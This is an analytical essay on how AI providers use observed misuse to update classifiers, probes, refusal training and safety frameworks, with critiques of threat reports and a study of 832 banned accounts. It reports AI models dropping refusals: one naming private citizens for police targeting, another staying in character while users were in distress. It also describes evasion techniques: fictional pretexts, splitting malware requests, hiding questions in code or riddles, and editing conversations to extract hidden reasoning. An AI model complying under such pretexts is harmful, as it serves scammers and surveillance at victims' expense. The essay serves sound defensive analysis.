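# How observed misuse of AI models feeds back into training, classifiers and safety frameworks

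## From a banned account to a changed safeguard: the steps involved

Companies that offer large AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), set rules for their use, look for violations and can close violators' accounts. Observed misuse is use of a deployed model that breaks these rules or serves a harmful end and that the provider has detected. Detecting, investigating and banning the people responsible produces records called enforcement data. Companies publish some cases in threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped.

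Banning an account removes one customer but leaves the model unchanged. Companies often say that misuse cases also make their safeguards stronger. For a case to have an effect beyond the ban, the company has to use what it learned to change the safeguards that the next person trying the same method will face, or to revise its assessment of how dangerous the model is.

### A phishing case

In a hypothetical case, someone opens a chatbot account and asks for an email inviting pensioners to donate to a charity that does not exist. The model declines. The user explains that the email is for a novel, and the model writes it. Over the next week the user asks for forty variants, then for advice on when older people check their email, then for a web page that looks like a bank's login screen.

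This is close to what happens in practice. When Reuters (2025) tested requests of this kind on six major chatbots, all six wrote phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords), most of them after mild coaxing or a simple pretext. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes how the company banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts that had used ChatGPT for help with phishing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a Russian espionage operation whose operators built AI workflows to register domains, send the phishing emails and check which victims had fallen for them.

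Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the company's handling of such cases into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. The invented case can follow the same steps.

Detection is hard because a charity appeal or a question about email habits looks harmless. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that flags or blocks harmful inputs or outputs, might catch the login page but miss everything before it. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company also summarises interactions and analyses the summaries together to find accounts that look abusive only in aggregate. Its staff also look for unusual spikes in activity and follow hacker forums and outside threat data.

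Investigators then work out what the user was doing and how. In this case they might notice that the novel was the pretext that worked, and that the classifier had scored each message separately. If the evidence allows, they attribute the activity to someone, perhaps by linking the account to five others with the same payment details, and then they ban all six accounts.

### Where the lesson can go

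Account monitoring is the fastest safeguard to update. Investigators add the payment pattern and the scam's web domains to the signals that trigger a review of other accounts, without changing the model or its filters.

The usage policy probably stays the same too. Anthropic told Reuters that its policy already prohibits phishing, and a policy needs rewriting only when a case exposes a gap or ambiguity in it.

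Updating a classifier is more promising. Engineers could write new training examples in which a fictional pretext leads to a usable email, complete with a placeholder for the link. They could also use refusal training, which changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. On this second route, Anthropic says only that when its staff flag harmful outputs, they *can* work with the training teams on the reward models, which score answers during training, or on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. Under "strengthen", Anthropic lists classifiers, policies and product safeguards, but not model training. An omission from a short web page is weak evidence, but it is a reason to ask for evidence on refusal training separately.

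A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, as opposed to what it will agree to do. For phishing, the natural measure is how many people the emails fool. Reuters and Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, ran a small test of this by sending nine chatbot-written emails to 108 older volunteers, about 11% of whom clicked. The reporters had picked the nine emails they thought most convincing, so the figure is likely on the high side. A company could build a similar test from its own case to find out whether its model makes a scammer more persuasive or only faster.

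The next step is the safety framework, a company's published policy linking model capabilities to required safeguards. Frameworks contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (Anthropic, 2025) quotes one of the company's thresholds as the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Forty fake charity emails are far from showing that ability. They would hardly affect a threshold for cyberattacks either, although a run of cases in which a model carried out whole intrusions might.

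Last, the developer could include the lesson in its next system card, the document it publishes with a model to report the model's tests and safeguards. The card might give the model's score on a new test of scam requests framed as fiction.

### What each safeguard changes, and at what price

Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, described the usual order of defences to Reuters. Filters check the user's prompt first. The model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, handles whatever gets through, and more filters check its answer before it reaches the user. Bans are separate from this sequence and apply to the customer.

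**Account bans** change who can use the model and can take effect immediately. Their main drawback is that some people are banned by mistake. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every ten appeals. In the previous half-year, it banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or about three for every hundred appeals. The ban totals also include breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported countries, so they don't measure harmful use alone, and the error figures leave out people who never appealed. Banned users can also return. OpenAI's October 2025 report includes a likely Russian influence operation that had come back after an earlier disruption.

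**Classifiers** change what reaches the user, and engineers can replace one without changing the model. In a 2025 Anthropic test, making a new classifier from reported attacks took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could add days. Anthropic expected adjustments to take one to ten days in many cases, and weeks to months if an attack exposed a design flaw. The new classifier also produced more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. On one set of advanced biology questions, the rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

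Some safeguards can be changed without retraining. A conventional classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind the labels, so a new policy means a new round of training. OpenAI built an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, that takes the written policy as an input each time it judges a piece of content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that staff can then change the rules in less time than retraining would take. This approach requires more computing power, and in some launches safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute. In the phishing case, OpenAI could add a sentence about fictional pretexts to the policy, and it would apply as soon as the new text went live.

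**Probes** do the same job as classifiers but read the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes anyway while processing text, so they need little extra computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe on one mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), while running even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. Google has deployed probes on Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports costs more than 10,000 times lower than those of a language-model monitor, with comparable accuracy. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the improvements did little against attackers who adapted. A probe also depends on the internals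 of one particular model, so the company must train a new probe to detect the same misuse in its next model.

**Refusal training** is the deepest change, because it alters the model itself and so applies wherever the model runs. It is also the hardest to adjust for a single case, because the same model answers everyone else's questions. If engineers make a model more cautious about charity emails, they have to check that it still helps real charities. Trained refusals are also inconsistent. Grok, xAI's chatbot, refused one of the Reuters requests but complied with it minutes later in a new session, and GPT-5 dropped its refusal when the tester added "Please help." Kramár and colleagues consider current refusal training too weak to rely on alone, so they built monitors around the model.

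### A test for claims of feedback

A claim that misuse led to a changed safeguard is fully documented when five things are public. The phishing case illustrates each one below, and both the case and its numbers are invented.

1. *The misuse observed.* The company describes the fake charity, the forty emails and the pretext. A statement that it "disrupted several scams" is too thin.

2. *The weakness diagnosed.* The company says which safeguard failed and why: the model accepted a fictional frame, and the classifier scored messages one at a time. This step is easy to miss, because a vivid account of the scammer's methods can pass for an explanation of why the defences let them through.

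3. *The change made.* "We retrained the scam classifier on requests framed as fiction" passes. "We strengthened our safeguards" fails, and so does the ban, which changed no safeguard.

4. *The measured effect.* The old classifier caught 30 of 100 such requests and the new one catches 90, while blocked requests from real charities rose from one in a hundred to two. A later drop in phishing bans would not be enough. Scammers may have moved to another company's model or found wording that the detectors miss. Anthropic found that AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6% over the period of a study of 832 banned actors, and a bare figure like that cannot show whether any safeguard caused the fall.

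5. *The resulting change, if any, in the risk assessment.* A system card, or a risk report (a periodic company assessment of the risks from all its models and of the safeguards in place), mentions the case and states whether it altered the company's judgment. "We considered it and it changed nothing" passes. For ordinary phishing that may well be the right answer.

Published cases stop at different steps on this list. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes in detail two groups of accounts, likely from China, that used ChatGPT to write social media comments. One group blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI banned the accounts but named no change to a safeguard, so the case completes only the first step. Anthropic (2025) banned the accounts behind an AI-assisted ransom operation and also reported developing a "tailored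 classifier", which is at least a specific change.

It is harder to tell which safeguards Google changed after the Reuters test. Readers know what the reporter asked Gemini and what Gemini wrote. Google then told Reuters that it had retrained the chatbot and deployed "additional safeguards", but declined to give details. The fix could have been refusal training, a new filter or both, and without knowing which, nobody outside the company can measure its effect.

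A company that fails the test may still have completed the steps, because the test measures only what outsiders can know. Publishing a precise diagnosis helps the next attacker, and Anthropic withheld some material from the public version of its 2025 safeguards report for that reason. If a step is missing from the public record, outsiders have to take the company's word for that step and those that follow.

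### Changes that start somewhere else

Safeguards also change for reasons unrelated to banned accounts, and people can easily credit misuse with improvements that came from another source.

Red-teaming is the biggest of these sources. Companies invite or pay people to attack their systems, then fix the weaknesses those people find. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic learned from such attacks that someone could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a block of computer code, or have the model answer in riddles that a filter could not decode without seeing the question. They replaced the old pair of filters with a single classifier that evaluates the question and answer together. Serious vulnerabilities fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per thousand attack attempts. These rates are based on only 13 and 2 vulnerabilities, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the weaknesses, the change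 and its effect are all public.

Observed misuse rarely comes with numbers like these because a company investigating real users knows only about the attempts it caught. A red team's organisers can count every attempt, including the failures. Red-teamers may also have help that criminals don't get. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it gave government testers direct access to its classifiers' scores.

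Outside researchers report weaknesses without being asked. In June 2026 Amazon researchers found prompts that got Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 past its safeguards, so that it identified software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within about two weeks the company had trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The Reuters test also belongs in this group, because the journalists used real phishing prompts but worked with consenting volunteers and stole nothing.

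Complaints about false positives push developers to loosen safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. Over several weeks, it rewrote the classifier's rules, produced new training data and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer cases in which a biology question sent the user to a less capable model.

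The sources can overlap. A scammer may copy a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) from a researcher's post, and a red team may borrow a trick from a banned account. Suppose that, in the same month, the company in the phishing case bans the six accounts, gets a call from a newspaper about the same pretext, and retrains its classifier. Unless the company says what prompted the retraining, the timing alone can't show that the bans did.

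## What companies say in their threat reports

Companies connect bans to better safeguards most often in their threat reports. The investigators who found the misuse write these reports, and most of the pages describe who the attackers were, what they built and what they asked the model to do. The company's own response usually takes up a sentence or two at the end of a case.

OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) started a similar series with four cases, including an operator who ran over a hundred social media bots for paying political clients. Anthropic's September 2026 report has 44 cases, counting each laboratory that the company accuses of copying Claude as a separate case.

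Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as the most notable and novel ones rather than typical misuse, and OpenAI calls its October 2025 chapter on users linked to the Chinese government a limited snapshot. Because neither company publishes a random sample, the reports can show what each company was willing to publish about individual cases, but not how often a ban leads to a changed safeguard.

### The response named in each case

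The table covers Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025, OpenAI's report of October 2025 and Anthropic's report of September 2026. It counts a response only if the company names it in the case study itself, and one case can appear in several rows. It includes 32 of the 44 cases in the 2026 report, leaving out the five on biology and the seven on laboratories copying Claude because Anthropic mostly describes its response to each set as a group.

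| Response named in the case study | Anthropic, August 2025 (10 cases) | OpenAI, October 2025 (7 cases) | Anthropic, September 2026 (32 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned or removed | 4 | 7 | 27 |
| Information shared with partners, authorities or victims | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| New monitoring or detection | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| A named classifier | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A change to model training | 0 | 0 | 1 |
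| Only a general phrase about safeguards, apart from bans and sharing | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| No response named | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The companies mention a ban in 38 of the 49 cases, a classifier in one and model training in one. Anthropic began developing the "tailored" classifier after the AI-assisted ransom operation of 2025.

A few entries in the table are judgement calls. For example, after finding a platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia, Anthropic used what it recovered to map the operation and "disrupt future misuses". That could mean a new detector or no specific measure, so it is listed as a general phrase.

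The counts are also a lower bound on what the companies did. Four of the five 2026 cases with no named response are cyberattacks, and Anthropic says at the start of its cyberattack chapter that it disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards in every case. Anthropic also announces new classifiers for explosives and weapons development at the start of its weapons chapter, but doesn't tie them to any one of the six cases that follow. A zero in the classifier row means that no case study names a classifier, though the company may have built one.

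The gaps in Anthropic's August 2025 report are harder to fill in. It describes no response in five cases, which involve a Russian-speaking malware developer and four fraud services, and makes only general remarks about them elsewhere. For one of the four, a service selling synthetic identities, the report lists the same techniques, word for word, as for a shop selling stolen cards. This is probably an editing mistake, but it means readers can't tell how the identity service used Claude or what Anthropic learned from it.

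The row for monitoring and detection combines watching for a banned person's return with looking for anyone who uses the same method. Only the second protects against other people who use that method. In about half of the 16 cases from 2026, Anthropic's wording suggests the first. For example, it tracks the "digital signature" of a Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur units in Syria, and watches for new accounts opened by a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. But after removing the account behind a pro-Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic, it built automated detections meant to block similar operations. In most of the other cases, the wording could mean either.

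Watching for returning users is still useful, because they do return. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while mass-producing fake news in Bengali. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

Some harm also continues after a ban. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so it kept working after the ban ended Claude's help with the engineering.

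### How specific the companies get

OpenAI's fullest account of how it uses its findings is one sentence in the summary of its October 2025 report. OpenAI says its safety teams use relevant information from disruptions to improve threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), detections, model policies and model behaviour. That list covers most of what a company could change in response, but the sentence refers to cyber operations in general. OpenAI doesn't say which of its three cyber cases changed a policy or a detector, or what the model now does differently.

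The vaguest statement is in the chapter on scams, where OpenAI says it has "reinforced our own ability to detect and disrupt scams" since its last report. It then reports further takedowns, which could reflect better detection or more scammers.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, released on 25 February 2026, follows the same pattern for at least five operations: a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men, fake law firms that preyed on people who had already lost money to fraud, draft emails offering American officials paid consultancy work, a campaign for an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, and pro-Russian articles for African news sites. OpenAI reports bans in all five. In the two scam cases, it adds that its policies prohibit fraud and that it works with other companies and the authorities, but neither is a change prompted by the case.

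Anthropic's statements vary more in detail. Its first report said that each case "fed into our broader set of controls", which gives almost no detail. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is more specific. A Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, improved its "cyber-focused classifiers", started prototyping systems for early detection of autonomous attacks and used the case in its policies on cyber harm. The report doesn't describe what the classifiers had missed.

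Model training appears only once in the table, in a case involving Chinese police and state security offices. A user asked Claude for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control", which could mean interrogation or close monitoring. In another of the linked cases, Claude complied over many sessions without being stopped. Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly" and says it is incorporating the findings into new safeguards and model training. Using them in training is sensible, since Claude abandoned its own refusal. But the work was still in progress when Anthropic published, and the company doesn't describe the new training data or a test of the result.

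Anthropic is most specific about covert distillation of its models, a misuse that also hurts its business. Distillation is an ordinary technique in which one model is trained on the answers of another. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly using it on Claude at huge scale, and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Several of the laboratories wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps it works through before it answers.

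Anthropic's API withholds the raw text of Claude's reasoning and returns a coded reference to it. Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into full text. In other cases, a common method was to edit the conversation before the reasoning so that Claude would reveal it. When Anthropic released the model Fable 5.1, it introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from altering the instructions, tools or messages before Claude's reasoning.

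For the editing trick, Anthropic reports what the attackers did, which weakness they used and what it changed in response. Those are the first three steps of a documented claim. The fourth is missing because Anthropic gives no success rate for the trick before and after the change. For Moonshot's method, it promises only "new methods" of defence.

In a November 2025 report on attackers' use of AI, Google's Threat Intelligence Group claims that Google changed the model itself. Microsoft appears in the OpenAI and Anthropic reports mostly as a fellow investigator. OpenAI sorts malicious requests using categories that Microsoft published in 2024, and Anthropic cites a July 2026 Microsoft report on one of the espionage methods that Anthropic describes. These references don't show what Microsoft changed in its own AI products after finding misuse.

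### Dates without measurements

A threat report records what a company claimed on a particular date, so readers can compare the claim with later events. Anthropic's reports on the two large Claude Code cases of 2025 are an example. Anthropic identified the ransom operation in June, and in August it reported that it had begun developing a classifier for that type of activity, along with a second detection method. It detected the Chinese espionage group in mid-September, and in November it reported that it had improved its cyber classifiers.

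The two groups used much the same pretext. The extortionist's instruction file described the work as network security testing under official support contracts, and the espionage group told Claude it worked for legitimate security firms and was testing defences. The pretext still worked on Claude when the second group tried it, despite any changes Anthropic had made since June.

That doesn't show that the new classifier failed, because Anthropic had only begun to build it by August and never says when it went live. The company also says that it eventually detected the September attack because the activity was sustained, and the earlier work may have helped.

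Anthropic's later reporting does not settle whether the defences worked either. In September 2026 it wrote that the method it had documented in November 2025 had since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, but it gave no update on the early-detection prototypes. More cases could mean that the defences were weak, but publicly available attack software had also spread in the meantime, and Anthropic may have been looking harder for misuse.

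Companies occasionally report that a safeguard had an effect, and these cases tend to show attackers moving elsewhere. Researchers at Zhipu, another of the Chinese laboratories, tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable model and gave up after its safeguards degraded the results. They switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. In another case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports, which suggested to OpenAI that the operation had gone ahead without the model. Neither company traces the safeguard that worked to an earlier banned account.

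The credibility of a company's claim depends partly on whether it makes the company look good. Anthropic had little to gain from disclosing that Claude refused the Chinese police and then gave in, so that admission is fairly credible. OpenAI reports that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" and gave the attackers in its cyber cases no novel abilities. These claims may well be true, but any company would want to make them, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check.

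Outsiders have had more success checking what the companies say about attackers. The security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had described groups whose activity overlaps with one of OpenAI's phishing cases. The journalism network Forbidden Stories had reported in 2023 on a surveillance vendor that Anthropic says it caught using Claude in 2026. In 2024 OpenAI rated a Russian operation called Stop News at three on a six-point scale of reach, largely because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites. The French agency VIGINUM and other researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI lowered its rating to two. The researchers could check the partnerships because the websites were public, but a classifier update leaves no similar public evidence for outsiders to check.

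Neither company explains in the three tabulated reports why it says so little about changes to its safeguards. Anthropic does explain why it withholds the names of institutions in its biology cases. It says the people involved are working scientists whom it does not accuse of intending harm, and that identifying them could endanger them.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

OpenAI found that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text or modifying code. This was the general pattern in its cyber cases. Such requests limit what refusal training could achieve, even if it incorporated every lesson from observed misuse.

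A Russian-speaking group wanted malware that steals passwords. ChatGPT refused to write it, so the group asked for components: code to run a program directly in memory, code to read the logins saved in a browser, and a small bot to upload files to Telegram. OpenAI thinks the group then assembled the parts elsewhere. In a Korean-language cluster, each account apparently handled a single narrow job, such as converting a Chrome extension for Safari.

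A model that refused all such requests would be useless to many programmers. OpenAI instead looks at patterns in an actor's behaviour over time, through account monitoring. This is in slight tension with its statement that disruptions improve model behaviour. Both can be true, because some requests in these cases were plainly malicious, but OpenAI says the model was already refusing those.

Anthropic's cases show the same pattern. An Iranian developer of spying tools made ten direct, openly malicious requests, and Claude refused nine. Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when the developer broke the work into smaller tasks across later sessions. Claude refused two other Iranian units when they asked for profiling or propaganda, but helped them with much of their surveillance software. One product was a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested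 users' identities. The espionage group of 2025 used software to split each attack into small technical tasks and hand them to separate copies of Claude. Anthropic says each task looked legitimate in isolation.

Two competitors reporting the same weakness in their own products is decent evidence that the weakness is real, but it is probably less common than their reports suggest. Someone who asks openly for malware, gets a refusal and leaves won't usually become a case study. The investigators mostly write about people who found a way to keep going, and splitting up the work is one of the main ways to do that.

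### The dating-app network

A studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps used Claude to write messages for AI personas, while advertising the service as fully human. Its chats with users contained hardly any of the suspicious fragments that splitting up the work leaves. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had held conversations with at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for them in those two weeks.

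The studio also recruited real people and mixed their profiles into the same feed, roughly one for every three personas. These workers handled what Claude could not, such as live video calls and following users back on social media, so that users with doubts could find proof of a real person. A small model from another provider suggested replies for the workers to tap, and an image model made profile pictures. After a limited number of messages, users had to buy more with in-app coins. The software generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

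The studio also used Claude to build the apps, but the conversations themselves showed little of the scheme. In them, Claude followed a prompt that told it to play a character, never disclose that it was automated, deflect requests for photos or video calls, and move through fixed stages of conversation. Anthropic says that the prompt read like an ordinary role-play or companion app, and that neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible from inside any exchange. Even the instruction never to disclose automation could plausibly be used to keep a character consistent in an app whose users know they are talking to an AI. The scheme was fraud because users were promised a fully human service, and nothing in the exchanges showed that promise. A classifier scoring one exchange at a time would also have lacked that information.

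In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude's reasoning identified harm, but Claude stayed in character. In some of these, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress. Refusal training could plausibly have helped in such exchanges, even though it could not have exposed the business as a whole. A model might learn to break character when a user is in trouble, however it judges the app. Anthropic doesn't say whether it used these exchanges for training.

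Anthropic banned the accounts behind the operation, including a fleet of throwaway organisations and accounts held by the studio's employees. It also informed the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and told Apple and Google how the apps got through store review, including their use of a component that switched on only during review. Most of the accounts came through Chinese proxy networks, and Anthropic notes that its broader detection of account abuse often catches such accounts. These measures suit a case where the evidence lay in accounts, payments and app stores, but Anthropic names no new safeguard against similar operations.

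Anthropic's August 2025 report had already described a similar scheme, a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that wrote messages for romance scammers and advertised Claude as its "high EQ model". It is one of five cases in that report for which Anthropic named no response. In 2026 Anthropic described the dating network as similar to the Telegram bot but much larger, with no new technique for misusing a model. It did not say whether the first case had changed any detector, or whether such a change had helped it find the second.

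## What a statistical study of banned accounts shows

Threat reports cover hand-picked cases, but Anthropic has also published a study with a much larger sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They looked for what distinguishes the most dangerous accounts, and they say Anthropic has already changed its safeguards based on the findings.

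### How the study worked

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and human investigation. The 832 are only some of the accounts it banned for cyber misuse that year. The researchers kept those with enough detail to match the activity to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques under 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages, such as getting into a network or stealing data from it.

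The team summarised what each account had done, then matched the methods in each summary to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

The researchers also scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points)** covers how clear the person's bad intent is, how skilled they seem, what threat intelligence suggests about them and how they try to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
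- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points)** covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Claude Code and the API earn the most points because attackers can use them to automate work.
- **Impact (up to 30 points)** combines scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers with investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences.

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them so that a zero for one doesn't make the whole score zero. Suppose someone builds working malware with Claude, and investigators give the account 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact because they know of no victim. Multiplying gives zero, while adding gives 55. The drawback is that the score measures how concerning the case is and can't predict whether an attack will succeed.

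### What marked the riskiest accounts

In the first six months, 33.5% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher. In the second six months, 56.1% did.

Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the risk score, so that they weren't comparing it with itself, and found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the rest of the score. Skill therefore accounts for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The Chinese espionage group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used.

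The strongest sign of a high-risk account was using Claude inside a network that the attacker had already broken into. Among specific techniques, the strongest sign was lateral movement, which is moving from one compromised computer to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Stealing stored passwords and planting web shells (hidden pages that let an attacker control a hacked server) were also much more common among the riskiest accounts.

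Two thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to write malware, so a malware detector would cover most attackers but wouldn't pick out the worst. A detector for lateral movement would be more informative about which attackers are the worst, but it would have covered only 6.5% of the sample.

Some of the pattern may come from how the researchers built the score. They describe lateral movement, password theft and web shells as carrying the highest "per-actor risk weight" in their scoring. If those activities earn points directly, accounts used for them will score higher by construction. It is also odd that people who used only the chat window, only the API or only coding tools had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles, because the vulnerability part of the score gives more points to the last two. Either the interface is worth few points, or the chat users scored higher on something else.

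Verizon used 11 months of the same data in its 2026 report on data breaches. The trade publication TechTarget reports that under 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. That is fairly good news for anyone building a classifier, since most of what it has to recognise is already well known. But people who defend networks ask about the same techniques.

### The changes that followed

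Guru and colleagues list several changes to Anthropic's safeguards:

- Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to cover behaviour that goes with high risk scores. The introduction presents this as done, but a later passage describes it as under way.
- It is developing signals for agentic misuse that ATT&CK doesn't cover, such as a model carrying out many steps by itself or deciding where in a network to go next.
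- On its most capable models, it now blocks prohibited requests in real time, including ransomware development and mass data theft.
- It sends riskier dual-use work, which both attackers and defenders do, through its Cyber Verification Program. This is a form of trusted access, which gives verified users capabilities that the company blocks for everyone else.
- It studies the cyber abilities of its most capable model before wider release, through Project Glasswing.

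They also mention talks with MITRE about adding agentic behaviour to ATT&CK, and continued sharing of findings with government and industry.

The researchers publish no measured effect for any of these changes. The first two follow most directly from the findings. Project Glasswing has the weakest connection to them, because testing a model before release doesn't depend on banned accounts.

The study describes attackers' activities in detail, but it also doesn't identify which ones the old classifiers missed. Anthropic could find out with data it already has. It could update a classifier with accounts from the first six months, then run the old and new versions on accounts from the second six months. Comparing their catch rates, and their false positive rates on ordinary security work, would show whether the update helps catch new attackers.

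### More dangerous attackers or better detection?

Guru and colleagues take the rise from 33% to 56% as a sign that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things. The share could also have risen because Anthropic got better at catching dangerous attackers, since the sample contains only people it caught. In the invented example below, the same mix of attackers uses the model in both periods.

| | First period | Second period |
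|---|---|---|
| Low-risk actors using the model | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Higher-risk actors using the model | 500 | 500 |
| Low-risk actors caught | 400 (40%) | 300 (30%) |
| Higher-risk actors caught | 200 (40%) | 380 (76%) |
| Higher-risk share of those caught | 33% | 56% |

This reproduces the study's headline result without any change in the attackers. The company at first catches both groups equally often, but the ratio of the higher-risk detection rate to the low-risk one then rises from 1 to about 2.5. For detection to explain all of Anthropic's result, the actual ratio would need to have grown by about that factor within a year, which would be a large shift. A smaller shift would still distort the trend. If the ratio had risen only from 1 to 1.5, the true share of higher-risk attackers would have gone from about a third to 46%.

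The study acknowledges that "improved threat detection techniques may have contributed to this increase". Anthropic was changing its detection in the middle of the study period, as its classifier announcements in August and November 2025 show. Its bans for all reasons also rose from 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), to 11.4 million a year later. These totals don't show how much better the company became at catching cyberattackers.

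Guru and colleagues cite what people asked Claude to do as evidence that the change was real. Between the two halves of the year, use of Claude to find accounts inside a compromised network rose 8.9% and use for automated data theft rose 6.2%, while use for developing tools such as malware fell 12%. They also saw people with less skill using Claude in live operations. This evidence is somewhat firmer than the risk levels because it depends less on how a classifier scored the activity. But it comes from the same selected accounts, and better detection of live attacks would produce the same pattern.

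The authors also report that the most common techniques and their frequency changed little over the year, and that the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. Yet the share of riskier accounts rose by 22.6 percentage points, which is a bit surprising. One possible reason is that many accounts were just below the cut-off between low and medium risk, so a few extra points each moved them into the higher group. Publishing the average for each part of the score in each half of the year would show where the extra points came from.

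The classifiers complicate this further because they help find the accounts and supply some of the impact points, and Anthropic then updates them using the results. If a classifier became more sensitive during the year, the same behaviour could earn a higher score in February 2026 than in April 2025. Any blind spots in the classifiers would also tend to persist. For example, someone who splits an attack into harmless-looking requests is less likely to enter the sample, and may get a low impact score if they do, so the study would give engineers little reason to look for that method. Human investigators can correct for some of this, since they find accounts by other routes and also contribute to the impact score.

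The study kept only well-documented accounts, and someone whom Anthropic bans after two requests leaves little to match to ATT&CK, so the median of 16 techniques probably overstates what a typical banned attacker does. The selection could also make the number of techniques look like a poorer guide to risk than it is. If accounts with few techniques entered the sample only when investigators found them alarming enough to study closely, the sample is missing the harmless accounts with few techniques.

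Anthropic could check the trend fairly simply by rescoring all 832 accounts with one fixed version of its classifiers and of Claude, which would remove any change in how it graded them. This would not reveal people the company never caught. The study makes a real rise in risk plausible, but the size of that rise is uncertain.

### Looking for misuse that nothing flagged

To find what its safeguards miss, a company has to examine conversations that no classifier flagged. There are far too many for people to read, and most belong to users who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic has described two systems that use Claude to summarise these conversations.

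*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for finding patterns across many users. A model first extracts basic facts about each conversation, such as the task the user requested. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions, and a model then writes a title and summary for each group. Analysts see the groups rather than the conversations. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, the system put 94% into the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

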